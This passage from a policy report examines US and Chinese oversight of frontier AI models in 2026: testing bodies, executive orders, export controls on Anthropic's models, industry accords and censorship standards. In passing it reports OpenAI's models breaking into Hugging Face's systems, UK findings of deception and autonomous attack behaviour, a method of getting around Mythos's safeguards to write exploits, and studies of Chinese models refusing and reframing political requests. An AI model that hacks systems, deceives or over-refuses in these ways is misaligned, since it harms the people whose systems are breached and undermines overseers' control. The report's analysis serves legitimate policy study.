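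Companies' public positions can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Trade associations can oppose a bill on their members' behalf, so a company can avoid taking an unpopular position under its own name. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to disclose the changes they request to a bill as well as their lobbying spending.

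### Whom the public trusts

Polls suggest that Americans distrust both AI companies and the government. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 62% answered "not too much" or "none". 59% gave one of those answers when asked about US companies developing and using AI responsibly. The difference is too small to suggest that people would rather leave oversight to the industry.

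In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans were almost evenly divided about their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. Republicans trusted it more than Democrats did, so some answers probably reflected opinions of the president more than of any agency.

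People can distrust government and still support regulation. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts, a larger share than chose the government or AI companies.

That preference is useful to a legislature, but it does not settle the hardest choices. "Independent experts" could mean university researchers, a public testing institute, or private auditors whom a developer selects and pays. Respondents probably imagined people with no stake in the result. The pollster did not ask who should appoint the experts or what should happen if a model fails.

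## Case report: how the United States handled model testing and release from 2023 to 2026

Since the Biden administration, the US government has had its own experts on testing frontier models at a small Commerce Department centre, now known as CAISI. They have never had the power to delay a model. In June 2026 other officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, and the experts seem to have had little say in either decision.

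### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST, the standards agency. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines on testing, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to new models before release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly published evaluations of a model from each company.

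President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as PPC Land reports, but he kept the institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also examine foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. But the same staff are supposed to help secure American dominance of international standards and guard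 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties. CAISI's conflict is milder because it neither funds AI projects nor licenses them. Still, an official who has to argue abroad that American models need little regulation has a reason not to publish evidence that those models are dangerous.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that the centre was still working on frontier models.

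### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

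The *Washington Post* gave another explanation, according to MeriTalk. It reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the War Department.

The reported objection to Burns was only about his ties to Anthropic, although he had also worked at OpenAI. The Commerce Department has not confirmed the reports, but if they are right, the White House was applying a political test. A government can have good reasons to keep a developer's former employees from testing that developer's models. A cooling-off rule would do this for every company, and it would have ruled Burns out before he was appointed.

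Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department did not say why. It promised a new director within weeks and made Arvind Raman acting director, according to Quartz (2026). Raman had headed NIST only since early June, and he still held both jobs in November.

The vacancy left the centre without a permanent chief while officials were working out how to review new models. The centre also had no obvious ally near the president, because David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March and nobody had replaced him. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House had recently announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, without naming the centre among the agencies involved.

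### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

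There is a reasonable case for withholding some results. Officials worried that new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's capabilities might guide someone who wants to misuse it. That risk would justify removing dangerous details from a report, but is a weaker reason for withholding the whole report.

The pause was only partial, as in July the centre published a 21-page study of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable model of its kind when it was released in June, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other downloadable Chinese models, but warned that people who run such a model themselves can still get around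 its safeguards.

The July study shows that the centre could still publish a detailed assessment about a month after a model's release. By November, AP was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The study was an exception, and its subject was a foreign competitor. Officials can easily defend a critical report on a Chinese model, but one on an American model could upset a company whose cooperation the centre needs.

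Rivalry between officials appears to explain the pause better than industry pressure does. The *Journal*'s sources described a struggle inside the government, in which some officials thought the new order gave another group the work that the centre was already doing. A week before the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter of 26 June to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and pointed out that the centre had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Developers still benefit when unflattering results stay private, whoever made the decision.

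### Reporting to the White House

AP also reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials, an office of the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a task force on AI and asked his science advisers for a report on its risks.

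Neither former official is reported to have said that anyone changed a test result. But such a change would be hard to detect under an informal arrangement, because a phone call may leave no record for Congress to request.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders without being weakened. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. UK AISI nevertheless warned in a report last summer that leading models had shown new levels of deception and autonomous attack behaviour.

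### A richer counterpart in Britain

Published comparisons of the CAISI and UK AISI budgets look inconsistent, mainly because AP and Transformer count the American budget differently. AP reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI.

| | AP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's annual funding | $10 million | About $15 million |
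| What it includes | Regular allocation | Regular allocation, plus half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years |
| UK AISI compared with CAISSI | About 8 times | Almost 6 times |
| Implied budget of UK AISI | About $80 million | A little under $90 million |

The two accounts therefore nearly agree about the British budget. AP's ratio better reflects the funding CAISI can count on each year, while Transformer's better reflects what the center could spend in 2026.

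UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. By Transformer's figures, it still has up to twice as much money per employee, which could pay for computing time or higher salaries. The Commerce Department spends far more on enforcement than on testing. Its export control bureau, BIS, spends $122 million a year on enforcement and has asked Congress to raise this to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). That money covers exports of every kind, not just AI.

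Transformer compared what the two testing bodies had contributed to recent releases. Developers often publish a new model with a long document describing its tests and known weaknesses. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but neither credits CAISSI with any.

A count of credits is an imperfect measure of performance, because developers decide what to include and CAISI may have given its findings to other agencies or kept them secret. The gap probably does not come from a lack of talent. Transformer reports that people in Washington rate the centre's technical staff highly, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. UK AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate either, so its better record suggests that a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation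 can do a good deal if it has enough money and the government's support.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed an order on 2 June that gave the main role in reviewing new models to other agencies. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult several White House offices and NIST.
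2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

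Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licences, permits or advance clearance for new models. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review.

The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although press reports usually put them before a public release. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. A developer could also offer less time, because the order sets only a maximum.

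In the order, Trump justified this design by saying that advanced models had created new national security problems, but that he did not want to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". PPC Land said the policy had come full circle, since Trump had abolished Biden's safety reporting 17 months earlier. That is only partly fair, because Biden's order required developers to report on their training and tests, whereas Trump's invites them to submit a model.

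Secret tests make it harder for a developer to train its model to stay below the threshold, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats every company alike. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not count as a covered model. CAISI tests for biological risks, but the order gives its parent agency only a consulting role.

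The order did not clearly put anyone in charge, and officials soon disagreed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also gaining influence because his department could restrict a model immediately.

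### The controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from the public and let selected organisations use it to look for security flaws. In the second week of June it released a public version with more safeguards. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

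The administration gave two reasons. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. Then Amazon told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown notes that this method reportedly let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Officials said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously.

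Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on law and technical facts, and that the letter did not meet that standard. A source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed the conflict partly on Anthropic's failure to understand its ideological differences with the government. If that affected the decision, the decision was based partly on the company's politics and not only on its model.

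It is not clear who made the decision. The letter came from Lutnick, but Transformer describes it as the result of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not say whether Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, as the *Journal* had reported.

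When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was CAISI's job. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic switched it off, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have had test results but decided mainly for other reasons. A published evaluation would have let outsiders judge whether the evidence justified excluding foreigners from every country.

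Kessler also explained why there was no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine ordinary export licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for a letter of this kind. Skipping the review saves time in an emergency, but it also meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department could formally ask whether a narrower restriction would work. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies when it should be writing rules for everyone.

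Amazon's role raises the question of whether it used the government against Anthropic, which competes with it in developing AI models. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. It could expect to lose money from the shutdown, which makes it more plausible that its safety concern was genuine. Even so, a large company could take its complaint straight to a cabinet secretary, which an outside researcher who found the same flaw probably could not have done.

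The restrictions ended in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, with these terms:

- Organisations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and so could their foreign employees.
- Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too.
- The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.
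- Lutnick could change the list at any time and tighten the controls again if circumstances changed.

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, though in July S&P Global described the change as a partial reversal. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles had pressed his department to reach an arrangement with the company.

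Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original safety concerns. The company may have fixed the weakness in its safeguards within two weeks, the first letter may have been broader than the danger required, or the government may have got the cooperation it wanted. Each explanation would suggest a different reform, and the public record does not show which is right.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

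OpenAI went through a similar review without receiving an export control letter. On 26 June it announced that it had shown its new GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them only to a small group of trusted partners. Officials approved these partners one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

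| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement | Request |
| Timing | After release | Before general release |
| Who could use the models at first | Nobody, because Anthropic switched them off | Partners approved by officials |
| The company's position | The process was not transparent or fair | Acceptable for a short time, but not sustainable |

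OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and the best route to making the models widely available within weeks. Officials later approved GPT-5.6, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved in that decision too.

The administration had a sensible reason for a gradual release. If a model can find flaws in software, giving it first to the people who run power grids and banks lets them repair their systems before criminals get the same tool. But choosing which partners get early access also lets officials do favours for companies, which can use the best model before their competitors do.

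OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it made its announcement two weeks after the government had in effect shut down a competitor's products. In July, after OpenAI's decision, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order. His remark could not have influenced OpenAI, but it shows how he understood the voluntary scheme. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

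### A framework the public cannot read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August the White House announced that the scheme had been finished on time, but would not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the framework itself was unclassified, although the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The public still had no copy on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

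It made sense to let developers read the draft, since the scheme depends on their cooperation, but withholding it from everyone else removed the check that public comments usually provide. A university researcher could not point out a gap in the rules, and a small developer could not object that the rules favoured larger developers.

At a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August, officials told representatives of more than ten companies that it would cover only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. The exemption suited Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had campaigned against early restrictions on models that people can download. It may also have a practical explanation, because officials cannot limit a downloadable model to trusted partners once it is public. But this is equally a reason to test such models before release, while the developer can still withhold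 the weights.

Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how the government evaluates models and what had justified the controls on Anthropic. They also called for public rules to replace changing temporary orders. The White House had reportedly still not put a single department or official in charge. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together.

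### The September accord

Serious incidents over the summer increased the pressure on the government. In the best known, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page agreement: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

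The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies promised to monitor what their models can do and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. The accord mentions possible future laws but doesn't propose any.

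The White House announced no way to enforce these promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump argued that the complexity of models makes them very hard for outsiders to examine, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch people who misused them.

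Trump was right that frontier models are hard to inspect. But UK AISI's findings show that outsiders can find faults that developers want to fix, and prosecuting criminals does little about a model that causes harm on its own. There was further reason for doubt on the day of the signing, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face incident.

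Sacks, who still advised Trump, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The chief executives of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, called it only a start. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Congress was not close to providing any of these. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid technical progress had made its earlier proposals obsolete and that members could not agree on new ones.

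### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and Wiles. Its task is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies.

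Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC. The group gave the government a clear point of contact, which it had lacked in August. But none of the four works for the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main testers of AI models.

Two of the appointments carry a risk of capture or political control. Kupor was a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders have helped finance the campaign for light regulation, though that connection does not show how he has acted in government. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and he also helps manage a voluntary agreement with both companies. What he learns in one role could help him in the other. But the president can dismiss him at will, and a company could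 try to use its cooperation on the agreement to win gentler treatment in the investigation.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no timetable until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. The White House then published the dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
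|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The summer's incidents resulted from this kind of failure.

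Fixed dates make the promises easier to check. From 1 January, journalists and members of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meetings. Each company also sets its own standards, so one company's minimum could be well below another's.

The auditors' independence is a greater concern. The companies will hire them, the arrangement that led to so many false reports in Gujarat. The published commitments do not include a central fund, random assignment or repeat checks by a second team. The companies also had only four weeks to find auditors, in a field with few qualified people. The task force could still improve the arrangement cheaply by having CAISSI repeat some of the auditors' tests, if the centre got enough staff.

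### One country and one administration

The administration changed after 2024, and with it the testers' political support. That explains the events of 2026 better than the structure of American oversight does. The testers have no legal powers, and the officials with power can ignore them, but the structure was much the same in 2024, when the AI Safety Institute published its evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

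By 2026 the models had also become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so any government might have kept more test results secret and acted more abruptly. Nobody can know how a Biden or Harris administration would have handled Mythos 5, or whether an agency with a legal duty to approve models would have blocked it, allowed its release sooner or missed the problem.

News coverage is also selective, so it could understate how much useful testing took place. Reporters heard about the controls on Anthropic because customers suddenly lost access to its models. If CAISI privately persuaded a developer to fix a fault before release, reporters may never have heard about it. Former officials who are unhappy with how things are going are also more likely to talk to journalists.

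Better comparisons may soon be possible. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026, and many of the same American models are sold in Europe. If the office examines a model that the US government has also reviewed, researchers could compare what each asked for, how long each review took and which faults each found. They would have to allow for the possibility that the developer may have fixed a fault after one review and before the other.

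## Case reports and model audits: how governments shape what models say and do

Officials who can hold up a model can also bargain over how it behaves. Before the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases. A government can influence a model openly, by regulating its content or by setting conditions on what agencies buy. It can also threaten the developer or have someone secretly alter the model. This influence can protect the public or control what people may read, and China's written rules do both.

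### China's question banks

Since August 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must assess its safety and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The current assessment method is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November.

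The standard lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of socialist values, and they range from promoting terrorism to undermining social stability and "harming the national image". The rest include discrimination, leaks of personal information and unreliable medical advice. The company writes its own test questions on these risks and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw random samples:

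| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of the 31 risks? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% are |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

A model could pass the first test despite giving many forbidden answers about socialist values. Each of the eight risks in the socialist values group needs at least 50 questions, so together they may make up only 400 of the 2,000. A model could then give forbidden answers to about half of those 400 and still score 90%, provided all its other answers were clean. The refusal test is much stricter, because the model may answer no more than 15 of 300 forbidden questions.

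A model that refuses every sensitive question fails the third test. It has to answer questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, but its answers must avoid the 31 risks. Companies therefore need to train models to give acceptable political answers, which may influence users more than refusals would.

Control also starts well before a model is finished. A company must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

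Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies helped write the test they have to pass, but gained no obvious freedom on political content. It is less clear how strictly officials apply the standard. Its American translators doubt that officials can enforce the most demanding parts while Chinese developers are racing one another.

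### Separating censorship from training data

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a study in which the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to nine models from China and elsewhere. They measured how often each model refused, how long its answers were and whether they were completely inaccurate. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused roughly a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3%. Pan and Xu attribute the gap to Chinese regulation.

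Chinese models might also repeat official views because they learn from an already censored Chinese internet, without anyone training them to do so. Pan and Xu asked their questions in both Chinese and English, and found smaller differences between the languages than between the two groups of models. This suggests that training data is not the whole explanation, but it is not decisive, because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another. Other researchers found that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model is in the weights and not only in filters on its website, but this does not establish how it got into the weights.

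Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, accept that comparing models by country can't isolate the effect of regulation, since the models also differ in data, design and training. The overall gap in political refusals also depended on which of their ten models they included. They therefore ran experiments within each model. In one, they changed only the setting of a request, using China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In another, they varied whether the request would help people act together and whether it supported or opposed the government.

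Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the same request when it concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often allowed criticism but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

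A model that helps with a petition in an invented country can write one, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why it refuses to help with one in China. Deliberate training is a more likely cause, but Liu and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause. They also found that the models refused some requests that involved only criticism, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. One reason may be that a company risks punishment if its model gives a forbidden answer but loses little if the model refuses unnecessarily. In Chinese, models more often changed the subject instead of refusing, so counting only refusals would understate censorship in that language.

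### Safety requirements and viewpoint

The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a way to distinguish a safety requirement from control of viewpoint by changing the country, party or politician in a request and checking whether the rule then requires a different answer. A ban on instructions for making nerve gas applies whoever the victims would be, but a ban on harming the national image protects only one nation's image, and in practice the government decides what harms it.

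A regulator could reasonably require a model to give the correct date of an election, since anyone can check it and a wrong date harms voters of every party. Requiring the model to avoid "misleading" claims about a candidate is riskier, because an official must decide which claims mislead. The more a rule depends on that kind of judgement, the stronger the case for letting someone outside the government judge.

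Changing the names can miss cases where officials write an even-handed rule but enforce it only against their critics, so it also matters whether they would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set political conditions on government purchases of language models. Agencies must buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

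The complaint behind the order had some basis. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, which is a clear factual error. But Google paused the feature within weeks, after public ridicule and long before the order.

An administration of the other party would keep the order's two principles but not its examples of ideological dogma, which all come from the left and include diversity programmes and critical race theory. A company that wants to keep its federal contracts could easily conclude that officials would look for left-wing bias and overlook right-wing bias.

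In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that was milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies must put the principles into contracts, obtain basic documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report biased answers. The guidance does not set a list of political questions or a pass mark, and it does not require companies to hand over their weights. The guidance is much less intrusive than the Chinese standard, but it leaves individual officials to decide what counts as biased.

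Developers paid more attention to political bias after the order. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier ones, and a month later Anthropic published its own test of even-handedness. Neither result shows that the order changed a model. Both companies tested their own products, and OpenAI had already told its models to be neutral on contested topics before July. A better study would compare saved versions of models from before and after the order. If answers had changed more on the subjects the order names than on equally divisive subjects it leaves out, that would be evidence that the order influenced the models.

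Purchasing conditions can also affect people who never deal with the government. The order applies only to federal purchases, but training a separate model for federal customers costs money, so a developer may prefer to change the model it sells to everyone.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company, argue that it is doing harm and ask it to change, but they may not threaten it to suppress views they dislike. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers to reconsider their ties with gun groups. According to the NRA, she also told the insurer Lloyd's privately that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

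The Court ruled unanimously that these claims, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. Lower courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such cases are for ordinary users. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' pressure on platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials because they had not shown that the pressure caused particular removals. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had begun doing so before the pressure. The Court did not decide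 whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

A chatbot user would find it even harder to sue than someone whose post disappeared, because the user has nothing to compare a slightly altered answer with and may not notice the change. The developer is much better placed to sue, if it is willing to fight the government.

### The War Department and Anthropic

The best-documented case of official pressure on an AI developer involves Anthropic. The War Department had used its model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop all except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data.

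The department thought that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports this view with the practical argument that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

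On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its two remaining bans. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners, or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. He was threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or indispensable. Amodei refused publicly, and the next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

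Those were threats by any of the tests in *Vullo*. What remained in dispute was whether the officials were punishing Anthropic's speech or insisting on a contract term, as any customer may. Two courts gave different answers, in cases under different statutes:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute cover a limit on use that a supplier states openly? | No | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
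| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Court set the designation aside | Designation stands |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on timing. The department had accepted tighter restrictions for two years, praised Claude and given Anthropic a top secret clearance. The government's records contained no mention of a supply chain risk before the argument became public. In a memo, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and even after the designation an official told the company that a deal was "very close". The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

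The appeals court treated the case as a dispute over control of the product. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the department would need new versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

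The courts were reviewing different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. A refused contract term is a believable reason to remove Claude from the department's own systems, but a poor reason to tell contractors to drop Anthropic from work unrelated to the military. Trump's language makes punishment the more natural explanation for that instruction.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The danger goes beyond contracts because developers also train models to refuse some tasks. If a supplier can be labeled a security risk for openly stating a limit, it might also be labeled one for training its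 model to refuse.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

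### Hidden loyalties

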